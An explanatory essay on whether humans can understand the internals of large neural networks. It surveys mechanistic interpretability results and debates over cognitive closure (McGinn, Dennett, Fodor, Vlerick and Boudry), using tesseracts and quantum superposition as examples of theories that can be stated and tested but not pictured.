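# Whether Humans Can Understand the Internal Mechanisms of Advanced AI Models: Cognitive Closure and Counterintuitive Theory

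## How a trained network can be fully visible and still not understood

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a very large number of simple calculations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks, as do programs that predict the shapes of proteins. Engineers set up a mass of adjustable numbers and run an automatic procedure that tunes them on examples until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. Anyone who has the finished file can read every number in it, but nobody can fully explain how a large network gets from its input to its output.

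Researchers and philosophers disagree about why people do not understand networks they can fully inspect. People may simply not have done the work yet. Human minds may be built in a way that prevents them from ever forming the true theory, a condition called cognitive closure. Or the true theory may be counterintuitive, meaning that people can state, test and use it even though it conflicts with their intuition or they cannot picture it. Choosing between these explanations requires some idea of what there is to understand inside a network and what would count as understanding it.

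### Weights, activations and training

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common function keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a neuron has weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so it outputs 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so it outputs 0. The weights stay the same once training ends, but the outputs, which researchers call activations, depend on the input.

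Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer turns a list of activations $h$ into $\sigma(Wh + b)$, where $W$ is the table of the layer's weights, $b$ is a list of constants that training also sets, and $\sigma$ is the fixed function.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how this works for text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness"). It then looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, including attention layers, which carry information from one token to another. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal traces if "baseball" came earlier in the text.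 Finally, the network produces a probability for every possible next token.

Each layer adds its result to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state of the network after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{neurons}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the bracket holds whatever the attention part and the neuron part of layer $k$ have added. (They leave out some rescaling steps for simplicity.) None of this arithmetic is secret or especially advanced. There is just a great deal of it, with billions of weights in a large model.

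Training sets those weights. A program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers choose the arrangement of layers, the data and the scoring rule, but they do not choose what any particular weight is for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that they don't need to, because they design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

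When a conventional program misbehaves, an engineer can open the source code and find a step that somebody wrote for a reason. A trained network has no equivalent document. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that networks are grown, not built. This slightly overstates the point, since people do design the layers, but they don't write the strategies that the model learns. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in its plain-language account *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

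### Where the ignorance lies

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and the representations it works on. The implementation level describes how the system is physically realised. Take the problem of putting a pile of names in alphabetical order. One algorithm repeatedly pulls out the earliest remaining name, while another repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC and a person with index cards as examples of implementations.

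Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a neural network's implementation as the matrix multiplications and the hardware that carries them out, and say that researchers know essentially everything about it formally. Researchers can stop the network at any point, read any activation exactly or change it, and repeat a run with the same result. A physicist with equivalent access could see every particle in the universe and move each one at will.

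We also know the goal fairly well, because people wrote it down as the training objective. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much this knowledge alone can predict, using work by McCoy and colleagues. They reasoned that a system trained to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where likelihood ought to make no difference. They tested this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. On a simple cipher, it was right 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues could predict this pattern without examining the network's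 internals, but the result doesn't show how GPT-4 got from the list to the answer 30 when it was right.

That gap is the algorithmic level. The public software spells out every multiplication, but it doesn't fill the gap, because the same software runs a network that can add and a network that cannot. The difference between them is in the weights. Researchers lack a description of what the weights do that is coarser than the weights themselves and shows which quantities the network works out, in what order, and how it combines them.

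Researchers disagree about which level of analysis the search for such descriptions belongs to. Ku and colleagues place it at the implementation level, by analogy with neuroscience, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the explanations it seeks at the algorithmic and computational levels. The second usage is more convenient here because it separates what is known about a network from what is not.

### Features, circuits and interventions

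Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it. Early researchers began by studying individual neurons, but this approach mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has neurons and so must spread each property over many of them. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

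Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses. The network usually represents it as a pattern across many neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) criticizes the literature for using "feature" sometimes to mean the internal pattern and sometimes to mean the thing the pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

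A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to approximate the first network's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. In symbols, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, where $h$ is the activations, each $\phi_i$ is a pattern in the dictionary, and nearly all the strengths $\alpha_i$ are zero. Researchers then label each pattern by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part. The number of features and how fine-grained they are also depend on the settings the experimenter picks.

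A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. To test whether a proposed circuit is real, researchers change some activations in the middle of a run, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes as predicted.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, an unfinished sentence ending in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". It might have memorized the answer from similar sentences in training, or reached it through an intermediate step that represents Texas. To find candidate steps, the researchers replaced some of the model's neurons with a more readable stand-in, a method described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. They found a group of features related to Texas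 between the features for Dallas and those that promote the output "Austin". They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features that represented California. When they went back to the Dallas sentence in the original model, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the output became "Sacramento".

This is decent evidence that the output depended on a step representing the state, but weaker evidence about the whole mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step route, and they chose this example from the cases where their method worked. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that changing a behaviour by an intervention is a much weaker achievement than precisely identifying the mechanism that produces it.

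### What it would mean to understand a model

Understanding a model can mean being able to predict and control it, having a true explanation of it, or having someone who grasps that explanation. These don't always go together, and much of the disagreement over whether networks are beyond human understanding comes from switching between these meanings.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour successfully, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as more precise control or a better design. Prediction counts only if it comes from knowledge of the mechanisms. Anyone with the weights can predict a network perfectly by running a copy of it, but this teaches them nothing about how it works. The letter-counting forecast about GPT-4 would not qualify either, because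 it came from knowledge of the goal. The definition is easy to satisfy in part, since it also accepts other practical goals, and an engineer who uses a fragment of a mechanism to adjust one behaviour has understood that much.

Prediction and explanation also differ in science generally. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls prediction necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. Barez and colleagues note that even after researchers identify a mechanism and confirm it by experiment, they can fail to control the behaviour reliably, for instance because other parts of the network compensate for the part they altered.

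An explanation of a network can match its outputs and still be false. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the total at somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they yield 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens. That method gives the right output for every sum the model gets right, but it is a wrong description of what happened inside the network. The researchers suggest that the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

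Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two standards behavioural faithfulness and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness, over some range of inputs, to the degree that its intermediate steps match the network's own. At each layer $i$, the activations $s_i$ implied by the explanation should be close to the network's actual activations $x_i$. This stricter standard matters once the inputs change. Barez and colleagues observe that two models with identical outputs may use entirely different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut, and that tests of outputs alone may not distinguish them until the shortcut fails in use.

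Researchers disagree about whether there is exactly one right set of steps to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is. Williams and colleagues doubt it, and point to biology, where scientists describe the same animal as a system of organs, as cells or as molecules, depending on what they want to know. The doubt is reasonable, but some accounts are still better than others. If the tracing is correct, the network did not carry a 1, so an account that includes that step is wrong at every level of description.

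Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow philosophers of science in holding that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it, so an explanation that nobody has read does not yet give anyone understanding. Faithfulness alone is easy to achieve. The complete list of weights, with the rules for multiplying them, matches every intermediate step perfectly because it is the network. People want a much shorter explanation that is still faithful, but even that is not enough. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, a compressed zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original.

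Can people, with whatever tools they build, find faithful explanations of the algorithms inside advanced AI models, or are some of those algorithms impossible for people to ever explain? If people can find these explanations, will they grasp them, or will they have to work with theories they can state and test but never picture?

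## The claim that some truths are closed to human minds

The claim that some things are permanently beyond human understanding is much older than neural networks. Its best-known modern form comes from the philosophy of mind and concerns how the brain produces conscious experience. The philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* argued that this question has an ordinary scientific answer, but that humans will never have it. Philosophers call this position mysterianism. McGinn still holds it. Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery*, a summary he verified in June 2026, describes the link between mind and brain as real but permanently beyond human understanding.

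Although McGinn wasn't writing about AI, anyone who says a network's algorithm may be closed to human minds is borrowing his idea, so it matters how good his case for it was.

### Which minds are closed to what

In McGinn's definition, a type of mind M is cognitively closed to a property P if and only if M's procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of P. M is closed to a theory T if those procedures cannot extend to an understanding of T. Closure is therefore relative to a kind of mind, and a property can be real even if some minds are closed to it. Monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, and armadillos cannot do arithmetic, but humans can do both.

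McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some possible minds could solve it and absolutely closed if none could. He leaves open which applies to consciousness. A mind that thought about brains the way we think about numbers, without relying on the senses, might find the problem easy. In a comment on his own blog, under the post *Mysterian News*, McGinn says he would not rule out an AI solving the mind-body problem, because it lacks the biases of creatures with senses, but he adds that people may be unable to understand the solution. If he is right, a network could contain a true theory that no human could form. This is the most direct way to apply his work to AI models, but it is shaky because it assumes that his argument about consciousness succeeds and that a network trained largely on human writing is free of human habits of thought.

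Closure in this sense has little to do with complexity. McGinn suspects that the true theory of consciousness is fairly simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution and is found across the animal kingdom. Language came much later, yet people have made reasonable progress in understanding it. He also thinks that larger brains would not help our descendants if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. So billions of weights are not, on their own, a reason to think a model is closed to us. They may only make the theory of the model unsurveyable, meaning that each part is understandable but the whole is too long for one person to hold in mind or check.

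### McGinn's argument about consciousness

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Brains cause conscious states, and they don't do it by magic, so the brain must have some natural property P that explains how it does so.
2. People could acquire the concept of P in only two ways: by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining experience reveals pains and colours but not how they depend on the brain. Analysing our ordinary concepts of pain and colour doesn't reveal this either.
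4. The senses present the brain as an object in space, made of parts in space. No spatial property could make it intelligible that the brain is conscious, so nobody could perceive P.
5. Scientists also infer things that they cannot perceive, but they form the new concepts by extending what they observe. They reached the concept of a molecule, for example, by thinking of much smaller objects of the same general kind as visible ones. What they observe in the brain is physical, and physical properties are enough to explain it, so this kind of inference never leads to P.
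6. Human minds are therefore closed to P, and to any theory that depends on it.

McGinn finds this partly comforting. If the argument works, consciousness seems miraculous because of our own limitations, and nothing in nature is actually mysterious.

As further support, he argues that a general theory of how brains produce experience would explain what echolocation is like for a bat. To understand it, we would need the concept of the bat's experience, and he thinks a creature can form concepts only of the kinds of experience it has itself. So even if people solved the problem for human brains, they could not understand the general theory.

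The argument depends mainly on steps 4 and 5. To support step 4, McGinn asks readers to imagine a perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. They may well fail, but that would be weak evidence about what a science could discover. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, build on this weakness to accuse McGinn of conflating two senses of "understanding". Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, goes further and says that the closure thesis is an intuition and not properly an argument. That seems too harsh as a description of the whole argument but fair for step 4.

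Step 4 may also be inconsistent with step 1. In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu (2016) notes that McGinn classes Descartes's dualism, the view that the mind is a separate non-spatial substance, as a supernatural theory. Demircioğlu argues that dualism is supernatural because, on that view, nothing spatial could produce a mind. But McGinn himself argues that nothing spatial could explain consciousness, so it is hard to see how P could still be natural. McGinn could retreat to the claim that people merely conceive of P as non-spatial, but then P might be a spatial property, and he would need another reason to think that nobody could perceive it.

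The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a different worry about step 1. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn's essays in the London Review of Books, he asked what the difference is between consciousness having no explanation and its having one that only God can understand. He wrote that the only substantive notion of explanation we have is of explanation for us. This objection has less force against a closure claim about networks, because a network's mechanism is in its weights whether or not anyone can describe it more briefly.

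In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, another review of the same essays, Dennett (1991) complained that McGinn had worked out the limits of science without looking at the science. He counted seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages. McGinn had written that an explanation of consciousness would need a level of description between experience and physical hardware, and that people probably could not invent one. Dennett replied that cognitive scientists already had such a level, namely software.

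Philosophers still disagree about whether a description at the level of software can explain experience. Fodor thought that the idea of computation explained how matter could reason but left it a mystery how matter could be conscious. Researchers studying a neural network, however, want only a description at roughly the level of software. When they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin, they had to explain one set of numbers in terms of other numbers. The gap that McGinn's argument depends on doesn't arise, because they did not have to explain what it is like to be the model, if it is like anything.

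### Elements and laws

Vlerick and Boudry summarize a more general reason for closure that McGinn offered in a 1993 book. McGinn conjectured that human thought is combinatorial, meaning that we understand a thing by finding its primitive elements and the laws by which they interact. He called this Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings, or CALM.

The liquidity of water fits the scheme, because it depends on how molecules are arranged and move. McGinn thinks conscious states do not fit it, because brain parts do not produce them in the same lawlike way. He says the same of the self and free will, and he extends his pessimism to meaning and knowledge. This would explain why philosophers have argued about these topics for so long while physics has made progress.

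McGinn's conjecture has two parts that need separate support. The first is that people can understand things only in this way, and the second is that consciousness does not have this structure. The second part looks a lot like step 4 again. A neural network, though, is about as combinatorial as anything could be, since it consists entirely of neurons doing simple arithmetic. So if both parts are true, networks are among the things that human minds are suited to understand.

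This is only partly encouraging, because individual neurons are the wrong elements for most purposes, and the conjecture doesn't imply that more useful elements exist or that there are few enough of them for anyone to track.

### Chomsky and Fodor on the limits of a biological mind

McGinn took the general idea of closure from Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky divided the things that puzzle people into problems, which human minds can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. He suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be a mystery.

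Chomsky argues that because humans are organisms, their capacity to understand should have a fixed scope and limits, as their other capacities do. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioğlu, 2016) quotes him calling this "a truism". His model is language, where the properties of the mind that allow a child to learn one type of language also make other possible languages unlearnable. McGinn applies this idea to consciousness and suggests that our talent for understanding matter in motion may be what makes us bad at understanding minds.

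Fodor (1983) called his version epistemic boundedness, the idea that something internal to human beings limits which kinds of problem they can solve, and so what they can know. Our concepts could be one such limit. As *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) explains Fodor's idea, a mind cannot entertain a hypothesis that its concepts cannot express. More evidence doesn't help, because evidence only helps a mind choose among hypotheses it can form. The argument applies to any finite mind with a fixed stock of basic concepts, so some thoughts would be unthinkable for Martians too, though perhaps not the same ones as for us.

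Dennett objects that Fodor and Chomsky also celebrate the human ability to understand infinitely many sentences. If we can understand all of them, he asks, why not the ones that state the solution to free will or consciousness? But an infinite set can still leave things out, as the set of even numbers leaves out 3. A person can also parse a sentence without grasping it, as when a five-year-old hears a line of relativity theory.

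A better objection is to the assumption that our stock of concepts is fixed. According to Dennett, Fodor held that every concept a person can ever express is innate, which would mean that Aristotle was born with the concept of an airplane. Few people will want to accept that. Even if Fodor were right, the innate stock has turned out to be rich enough to include electrons and curved space-time, which nobody could have predicted by studying Aristotle, and we have no independent way of telling where its limits are.

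*Epistemic boundedness* adds other possible sources of limits, which it calls syntactic, abductive and implementational. Roughly, a mind might have the right concepts but be unable to combine them in the right way, never guess the right combination, or lack the memory and time to work with it. For a large network, the last two seem a greater threat than missing concepts. They are also the limits that computers and large research teams are most likely to relieve.

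### What a closure claim has to show

Many things are unknown without being closed to human minds. Vlerick and Boudry draw from McGinn's writings three conditions that they consider individually necessary and jointly sufficient for cognitive closure.

The barrier has to be cognitive. No creature in our position, however intelligent, could observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, and no one can predict the outcome of a truly indeterministic process. These barriers are external, and so is the one a company creates by keeping a model's weights secret, which publishing the weights would remove.

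The barrier also has to hold in principle. A truth isn't closed to human minds just because nobody has found it, or even because nobody ever will for lack of time, money or interest. Most present ignorance about networks could easily have such practical causes. Developers have produced models much faster than researchers have been able to study them, which alone would leave most mechanisms unexplained.

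Finally, a property is closed to human minds only if people cannot produce any true theory of it. Researchers already have partial, tested accounts of some steps inside some models, so it is false that neural networks in general are closed to human minds. A defensible claim would have to name something narrower, such as a particular quantity that a model computes and that no human could ever learn to describe.

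### From "there are limits" to "this is beyond them"

Human minds are quite plausibly closed to something. If the world exists independently of us, nothing guarantees that all of it will fit our concepts. Demircioğlu accepts this, and Dennett says he has no quarrel with the possibility in principle. But Demircioğlu notes that the world's independence from us doesn't establish whether any properties are actually closed to us, or which ones.

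McGinn admits that the mere possibility of cognitive closure is not enough to make his case, and that a long history of failure is suggestive but not conclusive. Fodor made the same point by contrasting two inductions. Pessimists infer from past failure that failure will continue, while optimists remember that problems that looked hopeless have "been known to turn inside out when somebody has a good idea".

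Closure claims do not have a great record either. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that humans could never have a true science of matter, because our ideas of matter could not stray far from what we perceive. McGinn cites Locke as a forerunner but concedes that Locke now looks wrong about this. Locke had noticed a real limit of perception, but he underestimated what people could do despite it, using mathematics and concepts that did not come directly from their senses.

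Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, argues that this claim confuses how we represent things with the things themselves. Biology does constrain how we represent things. Infants, for example, expect objects to move only when something touches them, and adults find some theories much easier to reach than others. Alien scientists might even produce theories that no human could read. But this would show only that some ways of representing the world are closed to us, not that any part of the world is, since we might represent the same part in another way.

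This distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the same part of the world might have no other adequate description. Vlerick is also optimistic because people extend their minds with writing, mathematics, instruments and each other, and nobody can predict what aids they will build next. Dennett makes the same point with long division, which he thinks a brain could not grasp without pencil and paper. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019) conclude in *The end of science?* that anyone who claims that a mystery is beyond human minds should have to show that no possible combination of such aids would bring us closer to solving it.

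Hardly anyone could prove that the right aid does not exist, and a mysterian could just as well ask the optimists to prove that it does. Vlerick and Boudry are more careful in their earlier paper, where they claim to have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind is open to everything. The sensible default is to treat a problem as unsolved until someone gives a specific reason to call it closed. McGinn tried to give one for consciousness, but his reason does not transfer to neural networks, so a closure claim about them needs its own.

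### Can a creature understand a question and be closed to the answer?

McGinn compares humans with other animals, arguing that if monkeys cannot understand electrons, there may be something that we cannot understand either. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because a monkey doesn't understand the questions either, and it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. Dennett says that to make closure convincing, McGinn should produce a real creature that definitely understands some question but definitely cannot understand the answer. Until then, people should expect to be able to investigate the questions they can frame.

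McGinn imagines a mind built on the principles of the philosopher David Hume, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. This mind could never form the concept of an atom. It could still notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could never understand the explanation that physics students learn in school. The example is coherent, so a mind can be puzzled by a question without being able to answer it. The example does not show that human minds have any comparable limit, and Hume was wrong to think that they had this one.

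McGinn's real-life examples are people born blind, who he says cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and humans in general, who he says cannot grasp what echolocation is like for a bat. Dennett replies that McGinn assumes these cases without arguing for them. McGinn argues on his blog that anyone who denies that such mysteries exist would have to say that nothing about sighted people is a mystery to the blind. That conclusion is uncomfortable for Dennett, though he is willing to say something close to it. Neither example helps much in deciding whether humans can understand neural networks, because both are about experience.

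The philosopher Uriah Kriegel turned Dennett's complaint into a principle in 2003. In the passages Demircioğlu quotes, Kriegel holds that anyone who understands a question must also understand its possible answers, so if we can formulate a problem, we can also formulate its solution. He regards this as a conceptual truth. If he is right, anyone who can ask how a network does something can at least state the correct answer, even if they never find out that it is correct.

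Demircioğlu gives the closure theorist several replies. One is that Kriegel himself concedes that there can be problems "whose solution evades us" and that an evolved mind cannot be presumed immune to every kind of principled ignorance. Another is that someone can understand a question about a property while having almost no idea what the property is, as when a person asks "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space-time'?" Demircioğlu also argues that some animal closure has nothing to do with failing to understand questions. If so, the comparison with animals still holds even though monkeys don't ask about electrons, and McGinn can use it without finding Dennett's creature.

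The second reply seems the most damaging to Kriegel. His principle is plausible for questions that contain their own possible answers, such as whether a model stores the capital of Texas in one place or several, but much less so for questions that begin with "how". Someone in the eighteenth century could ask how children come to resemble their parents, and understand the question, without being able to formulate any answer that mentioned DNA. Humans turned out to be capable of understanding the answer, but their ability to ask the question did not guarantee this. Similarly, researchers can ask how GPT-4 counts the letters in a list, but that does not guarantee that they can understand the answer.

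## The difference between a closed theory and a counterintuitive one

It is easy to confuse a theory that nobody can form with one that nobody can picture, because both are bewildering. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confused the two in the case of consciousness, and anyone who calls neural networks incomprehensible could make the same mistake.

### Having a true theory and grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry separate a theory's relation to the world from its relation to a mind. People have representational access to a part of the world if they can state a true theory of it, test the theory and use it. They have imaginative understanding if they also grasp the theory intuitively. (The 2017 paper calls this psychological understanding. Vlerick and Boudry changed the name in *The end of science?*, their later paper with the physicist Taner Edis, because "psychological" seemed too broad.)

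Access depends on what the world is like, but grasp of a theory doesn't. If the Sun circled the Earth, modern astronomy would be false and astronomers would have no access to the true layout of the solar system. A student can master Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre, equally well however the planets move.

This gives four possible "cognitive predicaments". Ptolemy, quantum mechanics and the dog are Vlerick and Boudry's own examples.

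| Predicament | Can people produce the true theory? | What do they grasp? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access and grasp | Yes | The true theory | The planets orbit the Sun |
| 2. Neither | No | They could not grasp the true theory even if someone handed it to them | Electrons, for a dog; consciousness, for humans, if McGinn is right |
| 3. Grasp without truth | No | A false theory | Ptolemy's astronomy |
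| 4. Truth without grasp | Yes | They cannot grasp the theory they have | Quantum mechanics |

According to Vlerick and Boudry, McGinn overlooks the possibility that people could have a true theory without grasping it. When a problem bewilders people, he infers that they have neither the true theory nor a grasp of it, and when a philosopher claims to understand consciousness, he assumes that the philosopher has grasped something false. This criticism is a little unfair, because McGinn also argued that people could not form the necessary concept at all. But if people can have a true theory without grasping it, their bewilderment alone cannot establish cognitive closure.

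Boudry and colleagues pose a dilemma for mysterians by asking whether humans are cognitively closed to the quantum world. If mysterians say yes, closure is compatible with having extremely accurate theories and is much less alarming than it sounded. If they say no, feeling baffled by consciousness is very weak evidence of closure, because quantum mechanics baffles physicists too. McGinn has in effect chosen the second answer, since he accepts that people have access to the strangest theories of modern physics.

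The table's examples work better as descriptions of where people stand at a particular time. A "no" in the table is supposed to mean that people could never produce the true theory. That doesn't fit Ptolemy's astronomy, which people eventually replaced with a better theory. Those who believed it were wrong, but they weren't cognitively closed. Quantum mechanics belongs in the last row only if nobody could ever come to grasp it.

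The table also has no row for a theory that people could never discover but would understand if someone showed it to them. On a smaller scale, students often easily follow textbook proofs they could not have invented. Vlerick and Boudry define closure as being unable to produce the true theory, so they would have to count such a theory as closed to us. McGinn's definition would not, because our concepts would be sufficient to grasp it. The difference could matter for AI, since a machine might discover such a theory.

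### What people can calculate about a tesseract

A tesseract is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Boudry and colleagues use it as an example of something that mathematicians can represent accurately but probably cannot imagine. Dragging a point one unit makes a line segment, dragging the segment sideways makes a square, and dragging the square upwards makes a cube. Dragging the cube one unit in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, makes a tesseract. Nobody can point in that direction, but we can still work out that a tesseract has 16 corners, because each drag doubles the number.

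Every drag leaves the old shape at the start and a copy at the end, so the number of corners doubles. The edges double too, and each moving corner traces out a new one. A cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, so a tesseract has 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges. The same reasoning gives 2 × 6 + 12 = 24 squares and 2 × 1 + 6 = 8 cubes.

| Shape | Corners | Edges | Squares | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
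| Segment | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Tesseract | 16 | 32 | 24 | 8 |

People can go further with coordinates. Each corner of the tesseract is a list of four numbers that are all 0 or 1, such as (1, 0, 0, 1). The distance between opposite corners is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, twice the length of a side. They can also work out what a slice would look like. If you cut a cube halfway along its long diagonal, at right angles to it, the cut surface is a regular hexagon. The equivalent cut through a tesseract passes through the six corners that have exactly two 1s. Each of these is $\sqrt{2}$ away from four of the others and 2 away from the fifth, so the slice is a regular octahedron, a solid with eight triangular faces.

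Someone can check all of this and still be unable to picture a corner where four edges meet, each at right angles to the other three. The usual drawing, a small cube inside a larger one with the corners joined, doesn't help much, because it shows all eight cubes but distorts most of them. A drawing of an ordinary cube also distorts its square faces, but people correct for this without noticing because they have handled real cubes.

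### What people can calculate about a superposition

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states that rule each other out in everyday life. Vlerick and Boudry describe this as being in two places at once.

Suppose a source fires single photons, the particles of light, at a half-silvered mirror. From there, two routes lead to a second half-silvered mirror, and behind it are two detectors. Quantum mechanics gives every route to a detector a number called an amplitude. To find the probability that a photon arrives, physicists add up the amplitudes and then square the size of the total. In the simplest arrangement, the two routes to detector A have amplitudes of ½ and ½, and the two routes to detector B have amplitudes of ½ and −½:

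$$P_A = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 1 \qquad P_B = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = 0$$

Every photon reaches A, and none reach B. If someone blocks one route, only one amplitude is left for each detector, and a photon has a probability of (½)² = ¼ of reaching each one. The obstacle absorbs the other half. So opening a second route to detector B stops photons from getting there. If each photon took one route or the other, a second route could only make arrival more likely, and the probability would be ¼ + ¼ = ½. Physicists have done this kind of experiment with single photons, and the results match the predictions of quantum mechanics.

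The arithmetic is easy, but no familiar picture fits it. If a photon behaved like a tiny bullet, a route it didn't take would not affect it. If it split like a water wave, it should sometimes set off both detectors, which never happens. Physicists disagree about whether it is accurate to say the photon is "in two places at once". In the general theory, amplitudes are complex numbers (numbers that involve the square root of −1), so they resemble ordinary probabilities even less. Boudry and colleagues add that physicists can do the same calculations without amplitudes, using Wigner functions, which look more like probabilities but can be negative.

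This makes quantum mechanics a weaker example of having a true theory without grasping it than Vlerick and Boudry suggest. They say that nothing prevents physicists from using the equations to describe particles accurately, at least if the theory is broadly correct. But physicists agree much more about what the theory predicts than about what it implies exists, so a sceptic could argue that they have an excellent method of prediction and still lack the true theory. Curved space-time is a safer example, because what general relativity describes is less disputed. Boudry and colleagues point out that GPS devices depend on our ability to represent curved space-time, but that nobody can imagine it as easily as an apple falling from a tree.

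### Hard limits, soft limits and help from outside the head

Boudry and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit on human understanding. A hard limit is a fixed point beyond which inquiry cannot go. With a soft limit, each step is harder than the last, but no particular step is impossible. The physicist Max Planck expected science to meet soft limits, with every advance making the next one harder and requiring more division of labour. Boudry and colleagues think any limits we reach will probably be soft.

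They also distinguish the limits of a bare brain from those of a scaffolded mind (a human mind together with its writing, mathematics, computers and colleagues). A scaffolded mind can model the climate, which a bare brain cannot, just as instruments can translate ultraviolet light into something visible to the human eye. They suggest that the scientific community understands everything involved in the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists detected in 2012, although no single scientist does.

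To show how badly a judgement based on brains alone can go wrong, they imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that human brains evolved among medium-sized, slow-moving objects and report that humans will never understand curved space-time. Humans did come to understand it, though their biology has hardly changed since then.

Scaffolds can improve grasp as well as access. People understand new things by comparing them with familiar ones, and one comparison can support another. Newton explained how a planet orbits the Sun by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Much later, the physicist Ernest Rutherford used the solar system as a model for the atom. Physics students learn this planetary model, find out where it fails and then move on to other models.

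Some comparisons to familiar things stay accurate as a person learns more of a theory. The uncertainty principle, the rule that a particle cannot have both a precise position and a precise momentum, is mostly a fact about waves in general. The shorter a sound is, the less definite its pitch, which is why a short click has no clear pitch. The same trade-off applies to the waves in quantum mechanics, so someone who knows this about sound already has some feeling for the principle.

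Practice helps too. Boudry and colleagues write that a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics even for trivial results. An expert often knows what kind of answer to expect before doing the full calculation, and can sense that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say why. Even experts may never understand the theory completely by intuition, but their intuition keeps improving.

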